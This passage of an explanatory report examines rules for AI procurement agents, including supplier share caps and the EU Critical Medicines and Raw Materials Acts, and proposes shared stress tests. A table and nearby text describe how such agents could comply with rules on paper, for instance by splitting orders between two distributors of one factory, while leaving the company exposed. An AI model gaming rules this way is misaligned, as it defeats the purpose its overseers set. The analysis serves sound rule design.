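A cap on each supplier's share is the easiest of these rules to write and enforce. If no supplier may provide more than 70 percent of a part, the agent must keep at least two. The manufacturer then loses its $300,000 discount, even if the risk of relying on one supplier is too small to justify that loss.

A share cap doesn't guarantee that the second supplier could take over. If the larger supplier failed, one with 30 percent of the orders would have to produce more than three times as much for that buyer. If the increase took six weeks and production stayed at its old level until then, the buyer would need about four weeks of stock to fill the gap. A share cap works best with stock, or with a contract that reserves spare capacity.

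The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act (2024) sets a similar limit for countries. By 2030, the EU should get no more than 65 percent of its yearly consumption of each strategic raw material from any single non-EU country. The limit applies at every relevant stage of processing, so buying ore from three countries doesn't satisfy it if one country refines nearly all of it. But the benchmark applies to the EU as a whole, so a company whose agent buys everything from one country doesn't violate it. Even if the EU met the benchmark, it could still lose almost two thirds of its supply of a material at once.

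### Awarding contracts on more than price

The infant formula and cancer drug shortages followed years of buying mainly on price. The EU's Critical Medicines Act is meant to change this for public buyers, such as hospitals. The European Parliament adopted it on 25 November 2026 by 592 votes to 35, with 30 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026).

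Buyers don't have to follow the new purchasing rules yet. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the compromise text that national governments endorsed in June, applies the rules only to purchases launched after the EU first publishes its list of critical medicines under a separate pharmaceutical reform. That reform takes effect on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). An earlier version of the list, from 2024, had 276 medicines.

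The final wording is weaker than the lawmakers' opening positions. In the European Parliament's *Critical medicines*, its negotiators announced the principle that "price can no longer be the sole criterion" for awarding contracts. The Council of the European Union's *Critical medicines act* (2026) described an obligation for resilience criteria to take precedence over price. Under the compromise text, buyers must set requirements that support diverse sources of active ingredients and reward reliable suppliers, but they can choose where to put them:

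- conditions for taking part in the bidding
- technical specifications
- criteria for awarding the contract
- terms of the contract

A hospital could, for example, accept bids only from companies with two sources of the active ingredient, then choose the cheapest. This might work well, since it protects supply before price is considered, and an agent could still award contracts by lowest price.

When the EU depends heavily on one country or a few countries outside it for a medicine, buyers must also favour products made in the EU. They can do this by reserving at least half the volume for those products in a contract with several winners, or by awarding points for the share made in the EU. The text requires the weight of those points to be one that "effectively achieves this objective" but gives no number. If the cheapest bid gets full marks for price and more expensive bids get proportionally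 fewer, a European product that costs 20 percent more than an imported one wins only if European production counts for more than about 14 of the 100 points.

Buying from European producers does not guarantee a diverse supply. Under the points system, a buyer could still give a whole contract to one European factory, because the Council of the European Union's text only requires buyers to consider choosing several winners, where appropriate. Its introduction warns that dependence on a single supplier threatens supply even when that supplier is in the EU. America made almost all its own infant formula and still had a shortage when the Sturgis plant closed.

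Buyers can also avoid the requirements if meeting them would be disproportionately expensive. The introduction lets them presume that a bid is disproportionately expensive if it exceeds a budget they documented before inviting bids. An agent with a tight budget could therefore qualify for the exception repeatedly, although the buyer must justify each use in writing.

Apotheke Adhoc's *Critical Medicines Act* reports that two German industry associations expect the Act to have hardly any effect in Germany, because German law already covers stockholding and the funding for manufacturers is far too small. Both associations represent drug makers, who would gain from more funding. Health Policy Watch's *EU Parliament Backs Critical Medicines Act, Sparking Supply Concerns in Africa* reports fears about the effect on African supplies. If European buyers secure medicines that would otherwise have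 gone to Africa, the Act could shift shortages from Europe to Africa.

### Two distributors, one factory

An agent can obey a share cap by splitting its orders between two distributors that buy from the same factory. The company's records show two suppliers, but a fire at the factory stops both. If two independent suppliers each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If two distributors depend on one factory with the same 1 percent chance of failing, they lose their supply together about once in 100 years.

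An agent required to use two suppliers can end up relying on a single factory without trying to evade the rule. If one factory makes a part more cheaply than any other, the two lowest bids may well come from distributors that sell its output. An agent that looks for the two cheapest suppliers is therefore more likely to choose two that share a factory than one that picks suppliers at random.

Each of the other rules has a similar weakness:

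| Rule | How an agent could obey it and leave the company exposed | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for losses in the worst years | Use the supplier's own low estimate of its chance of failing | Have someone outside purchasing set the probabilities |
| Survive longer than the supplier takes to recover | Accept an optimistic recovery time | Compare it with past stoppages at similar plants |
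| Hold four months of stock on average | Hold eight months of a common chip and none of a scarce one | Set the requirement for each part |
| Limit each supplier to 70% | Use two distributors of one factory | Apply the limit to factories and their key inputs |
| Judge bids on more than price | Give security of supply 1 point out of 100 | Set a minimum weight |

The stricter versions need information that buyers often lack. American hospitals usually couldn't tell which factory made a generic drug, and a distributor may keep its source secret so that customers don't buy from the source directly. A company can require disclosure in the contract, but a small buyer may not have the bargaining power to insist.

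The Critical Medicines Act deals with part of this problem. Repackaging, labelling and quality testing don't count as manufacturing, so a company can't import finished pills, put them in new boxes and call them European. Putting pills into blister packs seems not to be excluded, because the packaging exclusion covers only "packaging other than immediate packaging". The introduction tells buyers to take into account the steps that add the most value, which should stop most attempts to exploit this. It also lets buyers rely on bidders' evidence, but bidders must supply documents that make independent checks easier.

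A requirement to withstand simulated failures is harder to meet without real backup than a rule about the number of suppliers. Two distributors that buy from the same factory count as two suppliers, but if a simulation removes that factory, both stop delivering and the company's time to survive falls to however long its stock lasts. The simulation can test this only if its data include the factory.

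### What a company can't do alone

A company doesn't need anyone's permission to hold more stock, include losses from bad years in its agent's objective, or calculate how long it could meet demand after a disruption. These measures can also give it an advantage over competitors, as Toyota had when it kept building cars in early 2021. A company has less reason to take them when its customers would bear most of the loss. Those customers can change this by paying for the protection or requiring it in their contracts, as Toyota did with its chip suppliers.

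Companies can also protect themselves in ways that fail when others do the same. Suppose ten buyers each need 100 units a week from the same main supplier, and each has named the same backup, which has 100 units a week to spare. Each buyer, checking only its own needs, would find that the backup could cover them. But if the main supplier fails, the backup can give each buyer only ten units a week, and no buyer could discover this from its own records.

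A shared stress test could show whether backup suppliers can serve all the customers counting on them at once. Regulators already test large banks by asking them all to calculate their losses in the same imagined recession. A supply chain version would assume that one factory had shut down, add up what all its customers expect to get from their backups, and compare the total with what those backups could produce. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act provides for stress tests of each strategic raw material's supply chain at least every three years. For medicines, regulators will combine data on all products with the same active ingredient and form, which an individual hospital could hardly do, to see whether the EU depends on a few factories or countries.

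Ideally, a test of procurement agents would run the agents themselves. Ezaki and colleagues' freight agents chose the same carrier without seeing each other's choices, so adding up companies' written plans might miss a rush that appears only when their software reacts to the same failure. Companies would have to let a regulator or a trusted third party run copies of their agents and repeat the test after major model updates.

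Stock requirements need coordination too. If every carmaker built up four months of chips in one year, their orders would rise by a third and could cause the shortage they were preparing for. Spreading the build-up over four years would raise their annual orders by about 8 percent. Under the Critical Medicines Act, one country's stock requirements must not harm supply in others, and governments must keep the timetable for building stocks proportionate. Governments will also share up-to-date information on stocks available to other countries, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Critical Medicines Act*.
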